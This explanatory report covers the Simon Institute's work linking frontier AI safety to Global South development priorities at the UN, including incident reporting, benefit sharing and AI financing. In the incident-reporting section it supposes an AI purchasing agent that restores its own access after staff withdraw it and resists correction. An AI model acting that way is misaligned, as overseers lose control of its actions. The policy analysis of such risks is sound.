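# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance: Linking AI Safety to the Concerns of the Global South

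## The institute and the disagreement it faced at the UN

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that advises diplomats and international civil servants on artificial intelligence (AI). Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 to help the United Nations (UN) and other international bodies deal with global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers such as pandemics or nuclear war that could do severe harm worldwide. Since 2023 it has concentrated on AI, especially the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, known as frontier AI.

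The institute's audience is the UN's 193 member states, most of which are in the Global South, the mostly low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Many of these governments approach AI as a development issue. They want computing power, trained people and a share of the gains, and they worry about the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build, run and profit from AI and those that cannot. The institute, by contrast, started working on AI out of concern about catastrophe. The public record of its attempt to connect the two concerns is small, and the institute wrote much of it.

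### From catastrophic risk to AI

Both founders came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and had started an effective altruism group in Geneva in 2015. Seifert and Stauffer announced the institute on the movement's online forum in March 2021. They argued that civilization can flourish in the long run only if humanity foresees and reduces catastrophic risks, and that governments and international organizations are the strongest means of deliberate coordination. They concluded that a small organization should help policymakers make better decisions when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor. They named the institute after Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and attention.

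The founders chose Geneva because almost every government has a diplomatic mission there, and they focused on the UN because similar groups worked mainly on national policy in the United States and Britain. They put "Longterm" in the name to signal longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today, and hoped the label would keep them from drifting away from their values. They were otherwise cautious, with no plans to make policy recommendations or run campaigns in the foreseeable future.

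The Simon Institute had little money at first. Its review of its first year, published in April 2022, reported funding of about 144,000 Swiss francs. It had asked EA Funds, an effective altruism grant-maker, for about $600,000 and received $46,000, because the funders wanted to see a track record before trusting a new organization with public-facing plans. Larger grants followed. The EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in July 2022, lists $820,000 from the Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation had set up to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has much the same purpose. Open Philanthropy, another large donor, recommended $1,461,194 over two years and categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

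The institute's largest funding came from people worried about the long-term future, and in Open Philanthropy's case about AI in particular. The Swiss government signed a smaller grant agreement, for 50,000 francs, but that too was for work on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or lasting potential. The institute was concerned with catastrophe before it took an interest in development. A sceptical delegate could fairly point this out, but it doesn't make the later interest insincere.

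The first-year review also acknowledges that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to concentrate on progress. Others asked why they should attend to unlikely disasters when so much of what was already happening looked dangerous. The Simon Institute found that UN bodies work within different narratives (security, development, sustainability, human rights) and that it would have to adapt its message to each. It recognized that using different framings for different audiences might confuse people, so it planned to explain each group's way of thinking to the others and to test messages before relying on them.

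One commenter on the review asked whether the UN mattered much, pointing out that governments had negotiated arms reduction treaties such as New START outside it. The institute itself made only a modest claim for the UN, describing it as a source of symbolism with some power to set agendas and design policy.

In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI, which it regarded as one of the most consequential technologies of the time. Its Digital Watch member profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, gives the fullest list of its work since then. The institute researches how international institutions for AI might work. It has run a three-part briefing series for diplomatic missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, live demonstrations of AI systems, and workshops to support negotiators. It also advises individual policymakers in private. It now makes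 recommendations too, which its founders had ruled out for the time being in 2021. During 2024 it responded to successive drafts of a UN agreement on digital technology, and in 2025 it proposed designs for two new UN bodies on AI. The profile is the institute's own account of its work, and a list of workshops doesn't show what the diplomats learned from them.

### Misuse and missed use

Governments were already worried about different things when the institute entered the debate. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, Gordon LaForge (2024), an analyst at the American think tank New America, wrote that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about "misuse", while developing countries worry more about "missed use". LaForge counts weapons, disinformation and loss of human control as misuse.

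Misuse requires a person who uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it could happen even if no user intended harm. The two go together in this debate because the same countries tend to raise them. The Secretary-General's office convened an expert group, the UN AI Advisory Body, whose 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* defines missed use as a failure to take up and share AI's benefits, either because people do not trust the technology or because a country lacks the skills or effective governance to use it. For example, a ministry might fail to warn farmers of a drought because it has nobody able to run the forecasting system.

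Poor countries fear AI's harms as well as wanting its benefits. LaForge argues that workers in the Global South were already losing jobs to AI when the same effect in America and Europe was still largely speculation. Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, says in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Sundeep Waslekar* (2026) that Southern governments worry about misuse in the form of fraud and crime, but seldom put catastrophe first.

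A grievance about who writes the rules underlay the disagreement over risks. The UN AI Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, primarily in the Global South and about three in five UN members, belonged to none. Those 118 countries were absent from the smaller groups where much of the early work took place. They may still have contributed to other international texts on AI, since the count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. A review that New America and Brazil's Igarapé Institute prepared for the G20 showed a similar imbalance. LaForge reports that two-thirds of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 percent came from Latin America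 and Africa.

Maxime Stauffer, the institute's co-founder, agreed with much of this complaint. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (2026), he argued that the Global North had largely driven Britain's AI safety summits, the G7's Hiroshima process and the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He said these efforts could not produce the universal and fair arrangements that AI needs.

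LaForge goes further, arguing that proposals to contain AI, such as a pause in development or an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would lock in the lead of the large firms that already have the technology. Licences and heavy reporting duties might suit the EU or China, but in Kenya or Brazil they could stifle start-ups and slow the spread of useful tools. LaForge wants the two sets of worries to carry equal weight, without ignoring misuse.

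This objection seems strong against broad licensing but is much weaker against a rule that applies only to the few developers at the frontier, since a start-up in Nairobi would fall well below any sensible threshold. ICT4Peace (2026), a group that works on technology and peace, proposes such a rule. It would set binding obligations on extreme risks only for systems above a set level of computing power and capability, and would leave most other matters to national discretion. But even a narrow rule can affect countries that build no models if it restricts which ones they may download or buy. ICT4Peace concludes that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless access to AI is part of the same bargain.

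Waslekar also argues that Southern governments want to use what leading AI scientists have made but do not want to discuss the catastrophic risks that the same scientists warn of. In Waslekar's view, staying out of that discussion may leave these governments following rules set by others, which is what they fear. Waslekar thinks the two sides' priorities currently make a single global system impossible, and recommends tying risk reduction to development aims.

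These analysts describe what governments want, but none of them speaks for a foreign ministry in the Global South. They agree on the basic pattern, though they write from quite different places.

### A Global South of several parts

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that the institute faced countries with differing demands rather than a single counterpart. They sort countries into four main types by capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions) and by policy orientation, which they judge from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

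| Type | Capability | Orientation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible, non-binding rules, coordinated within a region | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Their own rules, infrastructure and agenda | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
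| External-embedding | Weak | Rule templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations |

Cai and Guan include no "high" tier because, in their view, virtually no Southern country comes near the United States or China across chips, computing power, models and capital together. Southern countries still differ widely from one another. More than 95 percent of people in Saudi Arabia and Malaysia use the internet, against about 41 percent in Nigeria and 32 percent in Rwanda. Cai and Guan admit that the boundaries of their scheme are imprecise. Singapore and the Gulf states are rich, and a country may belong to one type on data protection and another on industrial policy.

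These types of country want different things, which matters to anyone trying to build support at the UN. The more capable countries may put their own industries and their influence over global standards first, while the less capable ones look for infrastructure and development finance. An offer of training places might interest a Pacific island state but not Brazil. Cai and Guan therefore expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, rather than a united Southern bloc in the near term. They do not name catastrophic risk among these issues. They write that early warning for agriculture, public health, access to education and digital identity are more pressing for most of these countries.

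They add that countries put development first because they judge that costly rules, adopted too early, may leave them little room to develop anything of their own, not because they are indifferent to risk. These countries could therefore be open to an argument about safety, provided it does not come with compliance costs.

### The Global Digital Compact

These differences came up in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Under its fifth objective, which covers AI, states began three things. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), 40 experts who assess evidence and make no rules. The panel must cover impacts, risks and opportunities and have a geographically balanced membership, according to the Compact's text as reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international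 governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a forum for all member states that first met in July 2026. Negotiators did not settle the terms for both until 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The third is work on how to pay for capacity building, which means helping countries gain the skills, institutions, data and computing power they need to use and govern AI. Stauffer described this work as exploring a global AI fund.

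Both vocabularies appeared early. The institute's 2023 submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, concentrated on the powerful models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The zero draft, the first full text that states received, included the statement that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us", as reprinted in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. That statement is easy to agree to, and it leaves open how much attention and money each half should get.

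The UN was also an odd place to pursue a concern about frontier AI. Cai and Guan observe that Southern countries have the most say in the forums with the most legitimacy and the least binding force, and General Assembly resolutions cannot compel anyone. The companies that matter most for frontier safety are in China and the United States. Stauffer (2026), in *Global AI Governance Should Distinguish Frontier Safety from Local Deployment Adaptation*, accepts that these two countries set the baseline for the safety of the most capable systems, while every country has to govern how people use AI at home. Stauffer also expects that most Southern countries will never develop their own frontier models.

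Yet those countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly, and a panel or dialogue they regarded as a rich-country project would have had little standing. The institute needed them to take up a warning about systems they had not built and could not inspect, when many of their delegates had come to the negotiations to ask for computing power, training and money.

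## How the institute tied AI risk to development

Before states had a text to negotiate, the UN asked outside groups what the Global Digital Compact should contain. The Simon Institute held three workshops to prepare its 2023 submission, with academics, diplomats, international officials, companies and civil society. It also read the submissions received by the end of January to see what it could add, and chose foundation models, which developers train on very broad data so that one model can do many tasks.

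The institute explained that developers grow these models more than they design them. A model gains abilities as developers add computing power, but nobody can predict which ones, and even its engineers do not know how it reaches its answers. This makes it hard to ensure that the model acts in line with human values, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

### Two causes behind many harms

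The institute listed harms that diplomats already knew about: bias, surveillance, misinformation, loss of privacy and growing inequality. It added two that experts feared from larger models, which might undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people's minds. It argued that all of these harms have the same two causes: developers are not accountable for what their models do, and nobody has adequate interpretability tools, meaning methods for seeing how a model arrives at its output.

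The two causes make each other worse. A handful of large corporations, which a single country can hardly regulate, do most frontier work. When a model does harm, its opacity makes it difficult to prove who is liable. Suppose a bank in Accra turns down loan applicants from one district on the advice of a foreign company's model. The applicants cannot learn why, and Ghana's regulator has little power over the company. An electricity supplier whose AI system did not stop when ordered to would face much the same obstacles. The institute concluded that people worried about either kind of case could work for the same remedies.

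This was good diplomacy because delegates could support it without believing in an AI catastrophe, and because the blame fell on companies rather than governments.

### Risk-informed development

The institute took its other link between AI risk and development from a report for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), *Risk-informed development* (Opitz-Stapleton, Nadin and colleagues, 2019). The report describes a way of making decisions that considers several threats at once, including the risks to a development plan and the risks the plan creates. Fossil fuels, for example, bring quick growth but damage the climate over the long term. Under this approach, planners should avoid creating new risks, use development to make people less vulnerable, keep learning from the results, and act on what they learn.

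The institute applied this to AI in both directions. AI that reliably followed human values could aid development by greatly improving health, farming or schooling. Development also reduces the harm from technology, since a hospital with backup generators and nurses who can work from paper records will cope better when an AI system fails. On this view, ordinary spending on health and power also protects against harm from AI, so a development ministry has a reason to include AI risk in plans it already makes. The institute paired the idea with differential technological development, a proposal from Oxford researchers to bring forward technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it.

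UN disaster officials took up the same approach. *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a study from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), treated AI and biotechnology as matters for the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement on disaster risk. The institute's founders then worked with UNDRR on *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), which argued that the way societies invest in infrastructure, armies and technology creates both opportunities and risks.

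Risk-informed development can give a ministry a reason to consider AI risk, but not a way to rank it against other risks. A government choosing between flood defences and preparations for a rare AI disaster still needs some idea of the odds, and the submission gave none. Generators and paper records would also do little against the worst outcomes the institute had in mind.

### What the four actions offered

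The institute's first proposed action was to build expertise. Scholarships would send experts from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. The UN would hire its own forecasters, and assemblies of ordinary citizens would sit alongside its AI experts. The scholarships were the document's most concrete offer to low-income countries, though the institute proposed nothing to bring the scholars home afterwards.

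The institute also wanted independent audits of advanced systems and a forum where auditing bodies could coordinate, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Regulatory Cooperation Forum. A country that could not afford to test a model might then rely on another country's findings. The institute called audits a win for everyone because, it said, companies were eager to prove themselves trustworthy. That seems optimistic about companies whose models might fail.

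Its third action was to share reports of AI incidents in compatible formats, with special consideration for poorer countries, where incidents often go unreported. A health ministry could then learn of a product's fault from reports abroad before buying it. The action also included legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

The last was to make safety standards interoperable, so that national rules could differ but still work together. A small state could keep its own values and laws and still buy products that met a recognized standard. But it might not have had much say in writing that standard, since most AI standards come from richer countries, as LaForge points out.

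### One reporting system, two incidents

The incident proposal is the clearest example of how one remedy might serve both sets of concerns. Staff would fill in the same form whether the failure was in a hospital tool that ranks patients by their risk of sudden decline or in a general-purpose AI agent that runs purchasing for an electricity supplier.

| Question on the form | Biased hospital tool | Agent that evades correction |
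|---|---|---|
| What was it meant to do? | Flag patients who need urgent care | Order parts and pay suppliers |
| What happened? | It ranked patients from rural clinics too low | It restored its own access after staff withdrew it |
| Who came to harm? | Patients who got treatment late, over many months | Nobody, but staff lost control for two hours |
| What is the likely cause? | Training records came mostly from city hospitals | Unknown |
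| What did staff do? | Asked the supplier to retrain it | Cut its network connection |
| Who needs a warning? | Other hospitals with the same tool | The developer and everyone else using the model |

Existing frameworks have much of this in common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several and finds that all call for a timeline and cover core harms such as physical and financial damage. The European Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. A small hospital could complete that initial report without an AI engineer, and the electricity supplier could submit one before it understood what had happened.

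The details of the form could still defeat its purpose. A form that accepted only reports of actual damage would exclude the agent that resisted correction, which is the kind of case the institute wanted the world to hear about. The "end date" can mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and for the hospital those might be months apart.

The hospital case is also much less likely to reach the database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), somebody has to notice the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. Doctors at a rural clinic would see a patient get worse but might never suspect the software. Language is a further barrier. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, used three public collections that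 rely mainly on English-language reports, and it warns that its figures probably under-represent incidents from under-reported regions. The institute was right to ask for special consideration for poorer countries, but it didn't specify what that would involve. Without local people to find and report incidents, a common format would mostly collect dramatic failures in rich countries.

### Whether the harms share remedies

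The claim about shared causes is weakest on interpretability. A face-recognition system that worked perfectly and that experts could fully explain would still be a surveillance tool. Some harms come from how people choose to use AI, and society shapes others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes the general point that AI and societies shape each other, which discussions of governance tend to neglect.

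One Latin American government used a model to predict which children were at risk of harm. The model scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables, many from administrative records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that their organization, Eticas, audited the model in 2019 and 2020 and found that in practice it detected poverty. It also often scored children unlike any in its training data. Accountability was the right remedy, but the government was the one that needed to be accountable, since no frontier developer was behind the tool. The finished audit remained unpublished.

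Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in a decade, while Britain alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. Government AI safety institutes do not fill the gap. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they have average budgets of about $10 million and study frontier models, with no mandate to follow how AI affects people once it is in use. Testing whether a model could help make a bioweapon and checking a hospital's records for bias are different jobs that need separate funding.

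Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the gap more to a lack of money than to a lack of skill, because people learn to audit when somebody pays for audits. They want development funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Eticas does such evaluations, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the lack of paid work is a serious concern for the institute's scholarships, because graduates might return to countries where nobody would hire them as auditors.

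The institute's argument is stronger for rules than for budgets. A legal right for auditors to inspect systems, protection for whistleblowers and a common incident form can serve both AI safety and development at little extra cost. But staff, research money and negotiators' time are limited, so the two causes compete for them.

### The 2024 response to the zero draft

In April 2024 the institute published a seven-page response to the Compact's zero draft. This account relies on a forum summary of that response, which SebastianSchmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, called imperfect. The institute praised the draft for proposing four new bodies or mechanisms instead of vague principles, and for building on existing institutions. It also found four things missing.

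The first thing missing was any recognition that AI is more than one technology. The institute wanted states to distinguish narrow AI, which does a particular job, from advanced AI. States could then spread narrow AI widely and apply safety rules to advanced AI, so access and safety would not have to conflict. This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when the institute had stressed what AI's harms had in common. The distinction also addressed the fear of missed use, since a rule for the most powerful systems need not slow down a tool for diagnosing crop disease. InkubaLM, a small South African model described in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, is a good example of what states could share. It handles specific tasks in languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and needs little computing power.

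The line is much harder to draw for general-purpose models, because the same system can advise a farmer and help a criminal write malicious code. People in the Global South use these models too. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the largest and fastest-growing groups of frontier AI users are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Narrow AI can also do serious harm, as the child-welfare model did.

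The distinction works better if it decides who has safety duties without restricting which tools countries may use. ICT4Peace takes this approach with its threshold for binding rules, which it compares to the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. Under such rules, a Kenyan company could build on a frontier model without taking on the developer's duties. It would still lose access if regulators held back a dangerous model, so access and safety would still conflict for the most important systems.

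The institute also asked for red lines, thresholds beyond which AI would pose unacceptable risks. The phrase has since become common at the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to IISD, which reports on international negotiations. But those who call for red lines may not agree on where to draw them. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, wanted enforceable red lines to protect human dignity and autonomy. Such lines could rule out systems far less advanced than frontier models.

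Its third request was for the Compact to acknowledge what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. According to *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), this role matters because it gives Southern governments something to regulate, and perhaps something to bargain with. Some Southern countries could host the data centres that train advanced models. Others have workers whose ratings of a model's answers help developers improve it, or programmers who could adapt freely available models into riskier ones.

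Finally, the institute objected that the draft did not say where and how countries would make decisions about AI. *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet* (Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues, 2024) also called for inclusive policymaking and for internet governance to return to development goals. It was written for the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together.

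### The Global South's own reasons to care

The institute's argument starts with how companies build AI, whereas *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) starts with the countries that will have to live with it. Abungu and colleagues define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work as well as people or better, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers.

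The first risk is economic. Many Southern countries have grown by offering cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing and IT support, companies in rich countries may bring that work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to factory jobs. The second risk is war. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and armed groups could get AI weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, as some already get drones. The third is repression, because AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock in countries whose courts and privacy laws offer little protection.

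The fourth danger is manipulation. In surveys, people in Brazil, India and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in richer countries, and Abungu and colleagues fear that trusting people will be easier to mislead. They also point to lower levels of education, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from studies of who believes misinformation.

The fifth, cultural subordination, is a problem for the institute's idea of shared remedies. Developers try to align models by training them on human ratings or a written set of principles. Both reflect the values of the people who supply them, so training meant to make AI safer could also make it more Western. One study that the paper cites attributes an OpenAI model's shift towards more secular answers to training on human ratings. The institute had suggested that standards could draw on Anthropic's written principles for its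 models.

Only the sixth danger, mass death or even extinction caused by AI with the wrong goals, depends on loss of control. A foreign minister who finds that danger far-fetched still has five other reasons to pay attention, so this is a better argument for many governments than the institute's own. The section on repression is harder to use at the UN because some of the governments it describes would be present.

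The institute did not write the paper, but its authors were already familiar with the institute's concerns. Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the publishers of the institute's 2023 report on hazards. Most of the six dangers in the paper are forecasts, although it gives present-day examples of AI in war and surveillance.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that Southern governments could protect their people through domestic law alone. Users can reach a blocked service through a virtual private network, and the data centres running it may be abroad. When they wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They want governments to set up expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states while the technology is still in development.

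Such coalitions might not push for caution. Abungu and colleagues (2023) cite climate negotiations in which some Southern countries argued that cutting carbon emissions would slow their growth. They ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Governments that believed this, and had no other way to get AI's benefits, would have good reason to oppose limits on it.

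## Sharing AI's benefits and limiting concentrated power

Stauffer's answer to governments that might oppose limits on AI is to make access to AI part of global governance from the start. He explained this most fully in his interview with Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The center published the interview in March 2026, but it probably took place in 2025, because Stauffer refers to the Global Digital Compact as an event of the previous year.

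### Science, safety and access

Stauffer wants AI governance to rest on science, safety and access. For science, he wants a body that tracks what AI can do and how it affects societies. He calls the Scientific Panel a promising start and likens it to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. He worries that AI is shifting economic power in ways no government has experience managing, and that states may act on wrong guesses about one another's intentions. Shared evidence would make such mistakes less likely.

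By safety he means a worldwide system for verifying that developers follow safety protocols, and nobody can reliably verify that today. He considers both loss of control and misuse real risks. He also acknowledges that the UN is far from running such a system, because only about 2 percent of its publications concern science and technology and most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology.

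Access covers capacity building and benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread AI's economic and social gains to more countries. Stauffer pairs access with safety mainly out of fairness, since he expects the value AI creates to collect in a few hands if nobody intervenes. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add a strategic reason in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A country with a small AI industry may stay out of a safety agreement, or evade it, if it thinks the rules would hold that industry back. Offering AI's benefits only to countries that join could persuade it to join and comply. Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s, similarly promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangers.

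These reasons lead to different policies. If access is a matter of fairness, a poor country should get it regardless of its views on frontier safety, but if access is a reward for joining an agreement, rich countries can withhold it. Stauffer does not say which reason he has in mind, though the difference would matter to a delegate from the Global South.

Wider access can also make AI more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could put powerful systems within reach of people who would misuse them, and that more competitors at the frontier could increase pressure to skimp on safety tests. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines redistribution and technology transfer with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. This package is close to Stauffer's, and one co-author, Jan Pieter Snoeij, has been a fellow at the institute.

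### Three risks for the Global South

Stauffer expects the gap to widen between countries that can build advanced models and those that cannot. Even using the models can be expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in early 2025 a year of ChatGPT's standard paid plan, which cost $240 everywhere, took at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, so this barrier may not last. But cheaper models don't help the roughly one third of the world's people who have no reliable internet access.

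Stauffer also fears inequality within countries. Even if Egypt or Kenya builds its own AI systems, he says, the gains are likely to go to elites. Figures on internet access make this plausible. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 percent of city residents had internet access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. A national AI programme launched with that gap in place would mostly reach people who were already better off.

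His remaining worry, dependence, connects development to frontier safety. Most Southern countries will rely on models from the leading AI powers, and unsafe models can reach them the same way. Suppose a health ministry runs its advice line for rural clinics on a foreign model, and the model has a hidden flaw that makes it ignore its instructions in rare circumstances. The ministry did not train the model and cannot inspect or repair it, and the flaw reaches every clinic at once. The ministry therefore has much the same interest in the developer's safety tests as an airline has in the tests on the aircraft it buys.

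I think this is the institute's best argument that a country with no frontier AI should care about frontier safety, because it starts from something the country will do anyway.

Test results only help a buyer who can refuse the product, though. A government with one affordable supplier and no staff to run an alternative might keep using a model even after learning it was unsafe.

States without frontier AI have begun to raise AI safety themselves. In November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit in Bridgetown to address the gap between AI's risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that AI was driving "the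 biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Mottley's position combines safety and access much as Stauffer's does, though this doesn't mean the institute influenced it.

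### What countries would share

In the short term, Stauffer wants ways to redistribute the value AI creates. In the longer term, he wants investment in digital infrastructure, energy and education so that developing countries can run AI systems and take part in the AI economy. He does not explain how the redistribution would work, which leaves open a question Dennis and colleagues ask: would it transfer the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money?

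The resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Each is of little use without the others. Chips, for example, don't help where nobody can run them or the power keeps failing. Stauffer's longer-term investments mostly belong here, as did the institute's 2023 scholarships. But he does not say whether countries should get their own chips, rented computing time or something else.

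Access to AI can mean an app, a paid connection to a model on a company's servers, or an open model that anyone can download. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. But AI developers that lose money may be reluctant to do this, and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Stauffer discusses open models but not prices.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share and perhaps the hardest to obtain. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. Companies may abandon voluntary promises once they succeed. OpenAI, for example, initially capped investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was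 reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

Someone would also have to decide who gets the money. Dennis and colleagues ask whether every state should receive an equal share, whether shares should depend on population, and whether the poorest should come first. If the money goes through governments, the elites Stauffer worries about may keep it. Paying citizens directly would avoid that, but outsiders would then be deciding how to distribute wealth inside another country. Education is the only remedy Stauffer offers for capture by elites.

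### Whether aid rules stand in the way

Stauffer's most specific financial proposal is to redefine official development assistance, the category of government aid defined by rules that donor countries agree on. He says most aid frameworks exclude digital infrastructure and AI, so the World Bank and Chinese development banks cannot fund AI projects. He thinks a wider definition would lead to substantial investment.

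The claim looks wrong as he states it. Development banks and governments already fund some AI capacity building, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Germany's development agency trains officials in AI governance. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa.

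The donors' definition of aid requires that the money mainly serve a poorer country's development and come on generous terms. It has no general ban on digital projects. The definition only determines what counts as aid and does not restrict other lending. The World Bank makes many loans on terms too close to market terms to count as aid, and China does not belong to the donor committee that sets the rules.

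Stauffer may still be right that donors spend too little on digital projects, but a wider definition of aid would not by itself create more money. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. The others could use a wider definition to relabel existing spending as aid, or to move money from clinics to data centres.

### The global AI fund

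Stauffer complains that talk of capacity building lacks depth. He says negotiators have not worked out how building capacity for AI differs from ordinary infrastructure projects, and that it is hard to attract private investors without serious cost estimates. He points out that internet connections are worth having with or without AI. The same is true of energy systems and education, which are also on his list.

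The Secretary-General's July 2025 report partly addresses the complaint. It sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and considers what kind of finance each could realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical position | Likely finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Public money, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, early pilot projects | Public money, aid and philanthropy |
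| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing facilities, some start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and private partners |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in business and public services | A similar mix, with better prospects for private investment |
| 4: AI developers | Trains its own large models | Mostly private investment and loans |

A Global Fund for AI would focus on countries at the bottom of this scale. It would help them reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and usable models. It would also help them develop a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The report estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

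It does not name those countries or estimate what the minimum would cost in any of them. It predicts that most candidates will be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states, which together number 92. Split equally among all 92, the fund would give each country $11 million to $33 million. That might pay for training, a small computing centre and some rented computing power, but not for the energy systems Stauffer has in mind. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2027 the computing power for a single frontier training run could cost as much as $1 billion.

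All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower. The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets for the global health agency Unitaid, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. The AI fund might need more than that at the start.

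Other funding may not reach the countries that need it most. An African AI summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, but the Secretary-General cautions in his report that several recent announcements do not identify where the money will come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the new schemes.

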